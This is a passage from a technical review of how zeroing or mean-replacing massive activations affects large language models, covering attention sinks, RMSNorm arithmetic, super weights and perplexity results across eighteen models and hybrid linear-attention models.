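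They don't explain the difference, but it may come from the networks' design. Each layer except the last turns negative values into zero, so zero may be very common. If a unit outputs 0 for nine images out of ten and 10 for the tenth, its mean is 1, which it never outputs. Zeroing the unit gives the normal value for 90% of images, while mean replacement gives an abnormal value for all of them. Massive activations are the opposite case, because their mean is close to the values the model normally produces and zero is far from them.

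Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, tried to avoid unusual values by setting each neuron to its most common value instead of its mean. They overwrote a random half of the attention neurons in Mistral-7B. The loss rose from 1.89 nats to 2.35 with the most common value, 2.43 with the mean and 2.49 with zero. Values taken from random or generated text raised it to between 4.5 and 5.9. When they overwrote 90% of the neurons, zeroing did slightly less harm than using the mean. The best replacement also differed among the four models they tested.

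#### When the choice matters

Zero and the mean gave similar results in Mistral-7B because most of those neurons have averages near zero, which makes the two replacements nearly the same. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) reports this pattern across several language models. The researchers overwrote the units most involved in grammar with each replacement and compared the drops in accuracy. In Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek and Mistral models, where average activations are close to zero, the correlation between the two sets of drops was 0.988 to 0.999. In GPT-2, where many averages are clearly nonzero, it was 0.541. Massive activations have averages very far from zero, so the two replacements differ greatly for them.

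Many researchers now repeat an experiment with a different replacement to check whether the result holds. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, used zeroing for their main tests of attention heads and feed-forward blocks, but they describe zero as an arbitrary value and reran the tests with means. The accuracy drops from the two methods correlated at 0.97, so their conclusions held. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) compares four replacements in a search for GPT-2 small's backup attention heads, which take over when other heads fail. A simple search that overwrites one head at a time scored 0.603 with zeroing, 0.691 with resampling, 0.699 with random noise and 0.753 with means, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

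#### Harmless for the wrong reason

Even when a replacement does no harm, the model may be reaching the right output by a route it does not normally use. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested how easily this happens by adding hidden pathways to four language models. The pathways stayed inactive on all ordinary test prompts, but an intervention could activate them. Interventions optimized by an algorithm to produce a certain answer often did so through a hidden pathway. In GPT-2 and Pythia models without added pathways, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on unusual activity in individual later units, but in Qwen2.5-7B the figure was about 30% for one optimized method on a grammar task.

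This is more of a concern for the optimal constant than for the mean, because an algorithm searches for the optimal constant and could find one that works only through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use. The mean is calculated without a search, and in LLaMA2-13B it typically differs from the value it replaces by about 1%.

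## Why can zeroing a few numbers ruin a model's predictions?

In LLaMA2-7B, zeroing overwrites at most four numbers at two tokens, yet predictions fail throughout a passage of thousands of tokens. The damage can reach the other tokens only through attention, because normalization and the feed-forward steps work on each token separately. Whatever they compute from an altered token stays in that token's vector until another token attends to it.

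The model's next-token predictions at the spike tokens hardly affect perplexity directly. A loss of 20 nats on each of two predictions in a 4,096-token passage would raise the average loss by only about 0.01 nat. Zeroing the massive activations in LLaMA2-13B raised it by about 7 nats. Nearly all the harm must therefore come from the spike tokens' effect, through attention, on predictions at later tokens.

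### How the large values arise

In LLaMA-style models, a feed-forward step computes

F(x) = W_down (SiLU(W_gate x) ⊙ (W_up x))

Here x is the normalized vector of one token, the three Ws are weight matrices, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. SiLU is a smooth function that leaves large positive inputs almost unchanged. Oh and colleagues traced the massive activations of Llama-3-8B to a few very large entries in the product inside the brackets. When they zeroed the rows of W_gate and W_up that produce the five largest entries, about 0.0005% of the model's weights, perplexity on WikiText rose from 5.75 to 104.57. When they instead zeroed all the other rows of both matrices, perplexity rose only to 10.15.

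Sun, Canziani and colleagues explain how a few outputs become so large. At LLaMA2-7B's spike tokens, SiLU barely changes its input, so the step multiplies one linear function of x by another. For the coordinates that hold massive activations, the result is approximately

F(x)_k ≈ λ_k (s · x)²

In this formula, s is a fixed direction that these coordinates share, s · x measures how far x points along it, and λ_k is a large constant for coordinate k. Doubling s · x quadruples the output. For most tokens, s · x is close to zero, so the output is not unusually large. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* adds that the learned multipliers of RMSNorm in the same layer help create the large values.

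The first token's vector points along s because of the token's position. The first token can attend only to itself, so each attention step applies the same linear map to its vector in every text, and the trained weights turn the vector towards s. Sun, Canziani and colleagues put each of LLaMA2-7B's 32,000 vocabulary tokens in first position, and 31,887 became spike tokens. Something similar happens to periods and newlines. In the early layers, many heads give most of a period's attention to the period itself, which approximates the first token's isolation.

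The residual stream then carries the large values until the feed-forward step of layer 31 cancels them. All 928 attention heads in layers 3 to 31 (32 per layer) read vectors that contain these values.

### What normalization does to the spike token

Every one of those heads reads the spike token's vector after RMSNorm has rescaled it. The averages that Sun and colleagues measured in LLaMA2-7B, 2,556.8 and −1,507.0, are enough to work out the result. Assume that the other 4,094 coordinates have a root-mean-square of 0.5, and leave out the learned multipliers g_i, which are the same for every text. The divisor is then

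RMS = √((2,556.8² + 1,507.0² + 4,094 × 0.5²) / 4,096) ≈ 46.4

Dividing by 46.4 turns the two large values into about 55.1 and −32.5, and an ordinary value of 0.2 into about 0.004. The two large values are no longer extreme, because RMSNorm limits each coordinate's magnitude to √4,096, or 64. But they still dominate the vector, since the other 4,094 entries are close to zero.

Zeroing the two large values reduces the divisor to 0.5. The ordinary coordinate of 0.2 now normalizes to 0.4, about 93 times its previous normalized value, and every other ordinary coordinate grows by the same factor. The normalized vector keeps its length but is almost perpendicular to the old one, with a cosine of about 0.01 between them.

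Scaling both large values together, by contrast, has almost no effect, because the divisor grows in the same proportion.

| Spike token's large values | RMS | After normalization | An ordinary 0.2 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,557 and −1,507 (the means) | 46.4 | 55.1 and −32.5 | 0.0043 |
| 2,697 and −1,590 (both 5.5% larger) | 48.9 | 55.1 and −32.5 | 0.0041 |
| 802 and −477 (a smaller pair) | 14.6 | 55.0 and −32.7 | 0.0137 |
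| 0 and 0 (zeroing) | 0.5 | 0 and 0 | 0.4 |

The smaller pair comes from the third and fourth largest magnitudes in the LLaMA2-7B hidden state that Sun and colleagues published. In the table, both are assumed to belong to the second spike token and to have the same signs as the first pair. Although they are less than a third as large as the first pair, normalization produces practically the same vector.

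The formula for the feed-forward step explains why the two values should rise and fall together. The factor s · x can vary from text to text, but it cancels when one coordinate's output is divided by another's. The remaining ratio of λs depends only on the weights. Sun, Canziani and colleagues report nearly fixed ratios as a general property of massive activations. In LLaMA2-7B, each value has a standard deviation equal to 5.5% of its mean. This is consistent with a fixed ratio but does not prove it, because two values can have the same relative spread and still vary independently.

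If the ratio between the two values is fixed, mean replacement removes variation that could hardly affect the later layers, because RMSNorm divides it out before the vector reaches attention. Even if only the larger value rose by 5.5%, the normalized pair would move no further than 55.9 and −31.2.

Chen and colleagues measured how much a spike token's normalized vector varies across 64 passages of text. In LLaMA2-7B, each coordinate had a variance of about 0.0001 or less from layer 3 to layer 31, compared with about 1 for ordinary tokens. This is close to the worked example, where ordinary coordinates with a root-mean-square of 0.5 would have a variance of at most (0.5/46.4)², or 0.00012, after normalization. In layer 32, the last layer, the variance rose to the level of ordinary tokens because the feed-forward step of layer 31 had cancelled the large values. Different spike tokens can have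 different constant vectors. LLaMA2-7B has two that are nearly identical, and Mistral-7B has three that differ visibly.

### How a constant vector attracts attention

An attention head multiplies each token's normalized vector by three matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. In LLaMA2-7B each of these is a list of 128 numbers. The score of token i for a later token t is the product of t's query and i's key, and the attention weights are

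p_(t,i) = exp(q_t · k_i / √128) / Σ_j exp(q_t · k_j / √128)

The sum runs over all tokens up to and including t. Because a spike token's normalized vector has only two large entries, its key is close to 55.1 times one row of the key matrix minus 32.5 times another, and so is almost the same in every text. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that the keys of spike tokens typically occupy only one or two dimensions of the space available to a head.

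A constant key receives attention if most queries point towards it. Chen and colleagues measured this with cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones. In LLaMA2-7B, the normalized vectors of spike tokens and ordinary tokens have a similarity of about 0. Multiplying them by the key matrix produces keys with a similarity of about −0.55. Ordinary queries have a similarity of about +0.50 with the spike token's key, but about −0.20 with ordinary keys. These averages agree with the scores Sun and colleagues plotted in 2024, which were often negative for ordinary tokens and slightly positive for spike tokens.

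LLaMA2 encodes word order by rotating pairs of entries in each query and key through an angle that grows with the token's position, which could turn a well-aligned key away from distant queries. Chen and colleagues found that two of the 128 entries supply about 75% of the positive part of the score, and that these two tend to lie in pairs that rotate slowly, at around number 55 of 64. That pair turns by about 21 degrees over 1,000 tokens, while the fastest pair turns by 57 degrees per token, so the same key can still attract attention from tokens far along in the text.

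In other heads, the queries are about as close to ordinary keys as to the spike token's key, and attention depends on the content of the text. Sun, Canziani and colleagues counted a head as having an attention sink if one token in the first half of a short text received more than 30% of the attention on average. In a LLaMA-style 7B model they trained, 46% of heads had one.

### What the spike token contributes

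Attention weights must add up to 1, so a head cannot set them all to zero when its output would not be useful. If one token has a high score and a tiny value vector, however, it can take most of the weight while adding little to the result.

Sun and colleagues separated the spike tokens' contribution from everything else. If C is the set of spike tokens, the output of a head at token t is

output_t = Σ_(i in C) p_(t,i) v_i + Σ_(i not in C) p_(t,i) v_i

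where v_i is the value vector of token i. They plotted the first sum for "Summer is warm. Winter is cold." and found it nearly identical at every token. Four other prompts gave similar results in layers 3, 15 and 30, with a different pattern in each layer but the same one across prompts. In their interpretation, the spike tokens supply each layer's attention step with a constant bias term. The evidence consists of plots for a handful of short prompts in one model, so it illustrates the claim better than it measures it.

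Chen and colleagues describe the same contribution as close to zero. They split LLaMA2-7B's value matrix into input directions, ordered by how strongly the matrix amplifies each one, and found that the spike token's vector lies almost entirely along the directions that the matrix shrinks to near zero. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) cites earlier studies that also found unusually small value vectors at sink tokens, including in Llama and OLMo models.

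The two descriptions are compatible, since a contribution can be both constant and small, but they differ on how it helps the model. On the first view, later computation uses the constant, while on the second, the model benefits because heads can avoid adding anything. Either way, the contribution contains almost no information about the text, so replacing the massive activations with their means should do little harm.

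### What changes after zeroing

Suppose, with invented numbers, that in one attention head a later token has a scaled score of 2 for the spike token and −4 for each of 100 ordinary tokens. The exponentials are 7.39 and 0.018, so the spike token gets about 80% of the attention and the ordinary tokens share the other 20%. If zeroing gives the spike token an ordinary key and its score also falls to −4, each of the 101 tokens gets about 1%. The ordinary tokens' combined share rises from 20% to 99%, so the head adds about five times as much of their value vectors.

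Zeroing also changes the spike token's own value vector. The value matrix normally shrinks this token's input to almost nothing, but zeroing changes the direction of that input. The token may then add content that later layers would not normally receive from it.

Both changes affect every later token, because all later tokens can attend to the first one. The changes begin in layer 3, so that layer's output contains unusual vectors throughout the text. Layer 4 computes its queries, keys and values from those vectors, again without a working sink, and its errors carry over to layer 5. By the last layer the error has passed through 30 layers, so a large rise in loss is not surprising, although we can't predict its exact size from this reasoning.

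The chain from massive activation to key to sink is too simple, because massive activations are not strictly necessary for an attention sink. *Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention Sink Mechanism*, from the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, reports that removing the sink token's value vector can restore attention sinks even when massive activations are completely suppressed. Some models trained with other forms of normalization also have sinks without massive activations. The paper proposes that attention sinks limit mixing among ordinary tokens, while massive activations limit mixing between the sink token and the rest. If so, zeroing massive activations does harm partly by letting the first token's content mix into the others, which removing its value vector prevents. However, restoring the sink doesn't guarantee that the model's predictions will recover.

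Training may also link attention sinks to massive activations. *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (Chen and Yao, 2026) shows that attention sinks can concentrate gradients, the signals that training uses to adjust a model's weights. This could explain why the two appear together even if a trained model could have one without the other.

Queipo-de-Llano et al. (2026), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, propose that models first mix information widely between tokens, then compute on compressed representations with little mixing, and finally refine individual predictions. In their account, massive activations control the middle phase, so zeroing them at layer 2 would disturb most of the model's layers. This fits the attention mechanism above.

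### Deleting the weight that writes the large value

In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested how much of the damage a massive activation could account for. They first deleted a single weight, which they call a super weight, from the original Llama-7B. This weight is in W_down in an early feed-forward step, and it produces a massive activation by multiplying an intermediate value that is already large. In LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA2-13B, the super weights write to coordinates 2533 and 4743, both of which hold massive activations.

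Deleting the weight reduced the massive activation by 75%. The researchers then ran the model without the weight but restored the massive activation at the layer where it first appears.

| Llama-7B | WikiText perplexity | C4 perplexity | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 5.67 | 7.08 | 70.11% |
| Super weight deleted | 1,211 | 764 | 35.14% |
| Deleted, massive activation restored | 721 | 476 | 50.09% |
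| 7,000 other large weights deleted | 6.08 | 7.57 | 69.22% |

Yu and colleagues conclude that restoring the activation recovered about 42% of the lost quality, as measured by accuracy. The recovery was smaller in perplexity. Deleting the weight raised the loss on WikiText by 5.36 nats, and restoring the activation reduced it by only 0.52 nats, about a tenth of the increase. The proportion on C4 was similar.

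The accuracy figure may be too high. On two of the seven question sets, HellaSwag and WinoGrande, the partly restored model's scores match the unmodified model's to two decimal places, which would be surprising for a model with a perplexity above 700. On LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, accuracy recovered only from 0.52% to 12.79%, compared with 73.51% for the unmodified model.

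A weight acts on every token, so deleting it also changes the same coordinate at tokens without massive activations, and restoring the massive activation does not undo those changes. The incomplete recovery is therefore consistent with the results of zeroing massive activations directly. The experiment shows that the damage from deleting a super weight overstates the importance of the massive activation it produces. The damage from zeroing rows, as Oh and colleagues did, may also overstate the importance of massive activations.

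Removing the super weight from Llama-7B shifted its predictions toward tokens that are common in any text. After "Summer is hot. Winter is", the unmodified model gave "cold" a probability of 81.4%. Without the super weight, the most likely next token was "the", at 9.0%. Across 500 prompts, the probability of "the" roughly doubled, that of a period rose fivefold and that of a comma tenfold.

Zeroing a weight can ruin a model's predictions when that weight multiplies a large input and so produces an extreme activation. A weight's size alone does not show whether zeroing it will have this effect. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) reports that zeroing the largest weights had no effect in Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma-2-9B-it. Qwen's largest weights reach 1.20, while those in OLMo-1B, a model with confirmed super weights, reach 0.83.

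### Another account: distance from switching points

*Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues) offers an explanation that does not involve attention. Many neural networks contain units that are off when a weighted sum of their inputs is negative and on when it is positive. The point where the sum is zero is called a nonlinearity boundary. An input close to many of these boundaries is fragile because a small change can switch units on or off and alter the calculation that follows.

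A massive activation can hold an input far from these boundaries. Suppose a unit multiplies the massive activation by 0.1 and the rest of its inputs add between −5 and 5. With a massive activation of 1,000, the sum is between 95 and 105, so the unit is always on. With the activation zeroed, the sum is between −5 and 5, and the unit switches on and off depending on the text. For a unit with weights w and bias b, the distance from an input x to the boundary is

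distance = |w · x + b| / ‖w‖

where ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector. Fahradyan and colleagues prove that a sufficiently large activation puts the input at any desired distance from every boundary in a layer, as long as it dominates the input and each unit gives it enough weight.

They tested the idea by zeroing the largest activations in three small models and counting how many boundaries cross a small neighbourhood of each input. They also measured consistency, the share of predictions that stay the same when an algorithm tries to change them by slightly altering the input.

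| Model | Activations zeroed | Accuracy | Consistency | Boundaries nearby |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small GPT, trained on Shakespeare | None | 63.48% | 59.38% | 11.65 |
| | Top 4 | 25.98% | 1.95% | 43.09 |
| | Random 4 | 63.67% | 57.30% | 11.62 |
| Pythia 160M | None | 41.21% | 6.64% | 2,483 |
| | Top 6 | 21.09% | 0.98% | 3,256 |
| | Random 6 | 40.55% | 6.05% | 2,518 |

An image model showed the same pattern, with accuracy falling from 71.88% to 59.38% when four activations were zeroed. The random controls rule out the number of zeroed activations as the cause, but they don't rule out other effects of removing a large value.

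This account is hard to apply to LLaMA2-7B. In the small GPT and in Pythia, the large values appear at every token, which makes them more like outlier features than massive activations in the sense used here. LLaMA2-7B has them at only one or two tokens, so they cannot keep the other tokens' vectors away from boundaries. Fahradyan and colleagues also note that LLaMA2 lacks the pattern they found at every token.

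The proof also leaves out attention and normalization. In LLaMA2-7B, RMSNorm limits every coordinate to a magnitude of 64 before the learned multipliers apply, so increasing a massive activation can't keep moving the input further from a boundary. Part of the argument still holds for the spike token, because a massive activation makes RMSNorm shrink the ordinary coordinates, along with any small disturbance in them. But this protects only the spike token's own vector, and changes to that vector affect later predictions through attention.

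Mean replacement cannot distinguish between the two accounts in models where both might apply, because both predict little harm. A value near the usual level would preserve the attention sink and keep the input far from the boundaries.

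## Do other models give the same result?

Other models usually give the same result for mean replacement, but the results for zeroing vary. Mean replacement barely changes perplexity in nearly every model that researchers have tried, as in LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA2-13B. Zeroing ruins some models, seriously damages others and has no measurable effect on a few, and no one has found a reliable way to predict which will happen.

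### Results for eighteen models

Owen and colleagues repeated the experiment on 18 models from seven developers, using separate averages for the first token and for later tokens. They divided the texts into pieces of 4,096 tokens, except for GPT-2 and OPT-6.7B, which can process only 1,024 and 2,048 tokens at once. Most of the models ran in float16, but Gemma-7B and the three Gemma 3 models ran in float32, which has a far larger range. The researchers tested every model with and without a BOS token.

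OLMo-2-7B had no massive activations in either condition. The table shows how zeroing affected WikiText perplexity in the other 17 models. The first three columns of numbers are for texts with a BOS token. A dash in the last column means that the model had no massive activations without a BOS token.

| Effect of zeroing | Model | Unmodified | Zeroing | Rise (nats) | Rise without BOS (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
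| Almost none | GPT-2 | 30.42 | 30.57 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| | Phi-2 | 64.40 | 64.30 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| | OPT-6.7B | 10.99 | 10.99 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Small | Gemma-3-12B | 5.49 | 5.52 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| | Phi-4 | 6.08 | 6.23 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| | Gemma-3-1B | 9.79 | 10.21 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| | Falcon-2-11B | 4.91 | 5.28 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| | Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 | 0.11 | – |
| Large | Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 109.65 | 2.31 | 2.38 |
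| | Gemma-2-2B | 8.05 | 101.73 | 2.54 | – |
| | Gemma-3-4B | 6.88 | 172.25 | 3.22 | 3.45 |
| Collapse | LLaMA-3.2-1B | 9.07 | 6,249 | 6.54 | 6.70 |
| | LLaMA-2-7B | 5.13 | 8,977 | 7.47 | 7.37 |
| | OLMo-7B | 7.14 | 15,550 | 7.69 | 7.15 |
| | LLaMA-3.2-3B | 7.26 | 18,441 | 7.84 | 8.02 |
| | Mistral-7B | 4.99 | 2.62 × 10⁷ | 15.47 | 12.79 |
| | Gemma-7B | 6.40 | 2.76 × 10²⁴ | 54.42 | – |

Owen and colleagues conclude that not all massive activations are "detrimental", a word they confusingly use for activations whose removal hurts the model.

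With a BOS token, mean replacement raised log perplexity by less than 0.002 nat on all three corpora in every model outside the Gemma 3 family. In Gemma-3-4B and 12B, the increase was at most about 0.01 nat. These results are weaker evidence than they look because a BOS token's activations never vary, so they already equal their mean.

The result for Phi-2 needs some caution because the unmodified model already predicted this text badly. Its perplexity of 64.40 is about seven times that of LLaMA-3.2-1B, a smaller model. Microsoft designed Phi-2 for texts of up to 2,048 tokens, so testing it on pieces twice as long probably accounts for much of the poor score. Its training data may also contribute. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) reports that WikiText scores became worse as models trained for longer on educational web pages, although their scores on every other test improved.

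The two largest perplexities in the table exceed the vocabulary sizes of their models. Mistral-7B has a vocabulary of 32,768 tokens, and its perplexity after zeroing is about 800 times that number, so it typically gave the correct token about 1/800 of the probability that a uniform guess would. Gemma-7B's perplexity exceeds its vocabulary size by a much larger factor. The perplexities of the other four models in the collapse group stay below their vocabulary sizes.

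### Infinity or about 9,000?

Sun and colleagues obtained their infinite perplexity for LLaMA2-7B without a BOS token. The missing token can't explain the infinite value, because Owen and colleagues also left it out and found a perplexity of 8,115.

The two groups probably divided their test texts differently. Without a BOS token, the unmodified model had a perplexity of 5.47 on WikiText in the first study and 5.12 in the second, and the first study's figures were also higher on C4 and PG-19. Using shorter pieces of text would raise the first study's figures, because more of the tokens would have little context before them. But this alone would hardly explain the difference between a perplexity of 8,000 and an infinite one.

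Numerical overflow is a more plausible cause, though it is still uncertain. A perplexity of 8,115 corresponds to an average loss of 9.0 nats, which is too small for the final exponential to overflow in float16. If the damage was similar in both studies, any overflow must have happened earlier in the calculation. One passage with an infinite loss would have been enough to make the average infinite.

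### Where mean replacement does cost something

Without a BOS token, mean replacement is a more demanding test, but most models still pass it. The clear exceptions are two Gemma 3 models, for which Owen and colleagues obtained these perplexities:

| Model | Corpus | Unmodified | Zeroing | Mean replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | WikiText | 8.47 | 266.79 | 9.00 |
| | C4 | 14.31 | 540.92 | 15.25 |
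| | PG-19 | 15.33 | 460.32 | 15.99 |
| Gemma-3-12B | WikiText | 14.35 | 15.87 | 14.91 |
| | C4 | 24.91 | 27.92 | 26.75 |
| | PG-19 | 25.66 | 27.51 | 26.31 |

In Gemma-3-4B, mean replacement raised log perplexity on C4 by 0.06 nat and zeroing raised it by 3.63, a contrast like the one in the original experiment. The contrast nearly disappears in Gemma-3-12B, where mean replacement raised log perplexity on C4 by 0.07 nat and zeroing raised it by 0.11. The next largest increase from mean replacement was 0.015 nat, for LLaMA-3.2-1B on C4. In all the other models, mean replacement raised log perplexity by less than 0.01 nat on every corpus.

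The losses in the Gemma 3 models could mean that their massive activations carry some information about the text, or could come from a badly fitting average. These two models also have massive activations at some ordinary words, and the protocol pools all the later tokens into one average. If the values differ from word to word, that average may be wrong for most of them. Separate averages for different kinds of token would help to distinguish the two explanations.

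Gemma-3-12B was tested without its usual BOS token. Omitting the token raised its WikiText perplexity from 5.49 to 14.35 before any activations were replaced, a much larger change than either zeroing or mean replacement caused.

### Why the BOS token matters so much for Gemma

For most of the 18 models, the BOS token makes little difference to normal predictions. LLaMA-2-7B scores 5.13 on WikiText with it and 5.12 without it. All the Gemma models do worse without it, and some fail completely:

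| Model | With BOS | With BOS, massive activations zeroed | Without BOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 6.40 | 2.76 × 10²⁴ | 3.11 × 10⁸ |
| Gemma-2-2B | 8.05 | 101.73 | 57.14 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 | 122.60 |

These three models have massive activations only with a BOS token. In Gemma-2-9B, zeroing the massive activations raised the loss by 0.11 nat, while leaving out the BOS token raised it by 2.96 nats. So the missing activations can't explain most of the harm from leaving out the token, unless later layers restore the activations after zeroing.

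A more likely cause is a mismatch with training. Google trained the Gemma models on texts that begin with a BOS token, so a text without one is unusual input for them. The token itself doesn't seem essential, since *What Makes Position Zero Special?* finds little difference in ability between models trained with and without it. After the longer of two training runs, for example, they scored 59.13% and 59.03% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short passages. Developers follow no common convention, so experimenters have to check how each model was meant to receive its input.

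Including a BOS token can also change which activations an experiment overwrites. Zeroing ruins Mistral-7B with or without the BOS token, but it acts on the first period when the BOS token is absent and on the BOS token itself when it is present. In the Gemma 3 models, massive activations remain without a BOS token but are much smaller.

### Five models with a different intervention

Raman, Sharma and Zhang (2025), in *Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models*, overwrote the large values slightly earlier, in the output of the feed-forward step, before the model adds it to the residual stream. Zeroing them raised WikiText perplexity from 6.52 to about 71,800 in Qwen2.5-7B and from 5.57 to more than 1.1 million in LLaMA-3.2-3B. In GPT-2, perplexity rose only from 14.80 to 14.91.

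This GPT-2 has a large value in coordinate 1591, so it must be the largest version, whose vectors have 1,600 entries. Owen and colleagues probably tested the smallest version, judging by its perplexity of about 30. Zeroing therefore seems almost harmless in both the smallest and largest versions of GPT-2.

Raman and colleagues also replaced massive activations with a mean, but they averaged the whole table of numbers, nearly all of which are small. This amounts to zeroing, and it did almost the same damage, with a perplexity of about 71,200 in Qwen2.5-7B. The result doesn't contradict those from mean replacement, which uses the average of the massive activations themselves.

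Raman and colleagues also zeroed the large values one operation earlier, in the product that the matrix W_down multiplies, and perplexity in LLaMA-3.1-8B rose only from 6.94 to 7.15. They report that this removed the massive activations from the rest of the model as well. This is hard to reconcile with the other results. When Oh and colleagues zeroed the weights that produce the five largest entries of the same product in Llama-3-8B, a closely related model, perplexity rose above 100. Raman and colleagues may have overwritten only entries that met the definition of a massive activation, so that smaller entries still supplied part of the large output.

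### Properties that do not predict the harm

Owen and colleagues looked for a property that separates harmful from harmless zeroing and found no clear indicator. Several obvious candidates fail.

Model size doesn't reliably predict how much damage zeroing does. Zeroing raised the loss by 3.22 nats in Gemma-3-4B but by at most 0.04 in the smaller 1B and larger 12B models when a BOS token was present. Very large models can also be badly affected. When Oh and colleagues zeroed the weights behind the massive activations, WikiText perplexity rose from 2.68 to 11,136 in Llama-3-70B and from 1.41 to 1,786 in Llama-3.1-405B.

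The size of the activations also doesn't predict how much zeroing them harms a model. Raman and colleagues measured a largest early value of about 450 in GPT-2 and 328 in LLaMA-3.2-3B, but it was LLaMA-3.2-3B that zeroing ruined.

The design of the feed-forward step predicts the effect of zeroing better, but still poorly. Some models, like LLaMA, multiply two intermediate vectors in this step, while others use a simpler formula with one vector. None of the five simpler models in the 18-model study collapsed. Zeroing was nearly harmless in four of them but raised Falcon-7B's loss by more than 2 nats. Of the 12 LLaMA-style models with massive activations, six collapsed, two were badly damaged, and the loss of the other four rose by 0.11 nat or less.

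### Do later layers rebuild the values?

Owen and colleagues found only one weak pattern, which links the harm from zeroing to how massive activations develop from layer to layer. Zeroing tends to do most harm in models such as LLaMA-2-7B, where the values rise quickly, stay nearly constant and then fall quickly. In Falcon-7B, the rise and fall are slightly more gradual, and the harm is smaller. In Falcon-2-11B, the values increase in several steps through the middle layers, and zeroing raises log-perplexity by only 0.07 nat.

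A possible explanation is that later layers rebuild what the experimenter removed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one model adds 2,000 to a coordinate in layer 2 and almost nothing afterwards. Zeroing the coordinate there keeps it near zero for most of the remaining layers. Another model adds 500 in each of layers 2, 6, 10 and 14. Zeroing the coordinate after layer 2 removes only the first 500, and the value still reaches 1,500 by layer 14. Because of RMSNorm, an attention head receives nearly the same input from a spike token with a value of 1,500 as from one with 2,000. Only the attention steps in layers 3 to 6 would receive a vector without the large value.

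The protocol could exaggerate this difference because it overwrites the activations in the first layer where they count as massive. If they grow gradually, that layer may come just after they pass 100, so zeroing removes only a small part of a value that later reaches the thousands. Zeroing is then a much weaker intervention than it is in LLaMA2-7B.

Queipo-de-Llano et al. provide some indirect evidence for rebuilding. They removed the feed-forward step's contribution to the first token's vector in the layers where massive activations develop. In Llama-3-8B, removing it in one layer prevented attention sinks throughout the model. Pythia 410M and Qwen2-7B develop their massive activations in several stages. Removing one stage only partly undid compression, the tendency of a single direction to dominate the hidden state, while removing every stage eliminated it. These experiments measured attention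 and compression but not perplexity.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues identified two feed-forward steps that write the large values in Qwen2.5-7B, one in layer 4 and one in layer 5. Zeroing the values after layer 4 could therefore leave layer 5's contribution in place.

Rebuilding doesn't explain every result. Gemma-7B doesn't follow the usual pattern across layers, since its largest values spike in the last layer, but zeroing still destroys its predictions. GPT-2 was almost unharmed even though Raman and colleagues describe removing the large feed-forward outputs wherever they arise, which should leave little to rebuild. It may have kept smaller contributions that never met the threshold, but it may also not depend on large values at the first token. The explanation also requires later layers to keep adding their usual amounts after the overwrite. They may not, because those amounts depend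 on the vector that the overwrite has changed.

No published test settles whether some of these 18 models are unharmed because later layers rebuild the zeroed activations. Zeroing the same coordinates after every layer, instead of once, would nearly settle it. If GPT-2 and Falcon-2-11B were still unharmed, rebuilding could not be the reason.

### Self-repair and dropout

Later layers might also compensate without restoring the large values. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found this kind of self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model completing factual statements. They replaced the output of one attention layer with its output for other prompts. In their examples, a later attention layer then contributed more than usual to the model's preferred answer. Some late feed-forward steps, which usually reduced that answer's score, reduced it less, but these changes only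 partly compensated for the replacement.

In self-repair, the later layers respond to the damage, whereas in rebuilding they do what they always do, as in the example of a value that grows in four steps. Nobody has shown that self-repair protects models from the loss of massive activations. McGrath and colleagues studied the outputs of whole attention layers, which vary with the prompt. Self-repair also doesn't explain why GPT-2 would compensate almost perfectly while Mistral-7B fails.

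Dropout, a training method that sets random activations to zero, may also explain some of the differences between models. Oh and colleagues found that the Phi-3 models differ in how well they withstand having weights set to zero. They suggest that dropout combined with longer training may have made the medium-sized version robust. Meta also used dropout for OPT, and zeroing hardly affects that model. But McGrath and colleagues observed self-repair in a model trained without dropout, so dropout isn't necessary for every kind of robustness. Testing the idea properly would require two models that differ only in whether they were trained with dropout.

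### Hybrid models

Some newer models, including Qwen3.5 and Kimi Linear, use linear attention in most of their attention layers and full attention in the rest. A linear attention layer keeps a running summary of fixed size instead of comparing each token with all the earlier ones, as full attention does. This saves computation on long texts, while the full attention layers can still look up individual tokens.

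In *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models*, Su, Sun and colleagues (2026) found that massive activations in these models rise just before each full attention layer. How far they fall between peaks depends on how many full attention layers the model has. In one family of models with 1.3 billion parameters, the activations kept about 18% of their peak value between peaks when one layer in 12 used full attention, and about 78% when one in three did. The one-in-12 case is an extreme form of rebuilding, because the model writes the large values again before each full attention layer.

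Overwriting a single layer would therefore miss most of the peaks. Su and colleagues instead zeroed the first token's four largest coordinates before every full attention layer, in six models with 340 million or 1.3 billion parameters. The averages were:

| Test | Unmodified | Zeroing |
|---|---|---|
| WikiText-103 perplexity | 11.63 | 20.10 |
| Accuracy on ten tasks | 51.63% | 29.43% |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 70.13% | 66.78% |
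| FDA (finding facts in documents) | 45.37% | 15.32% |
| Hardest needle-in-a-haystack test | 36.93% | 4.27% |

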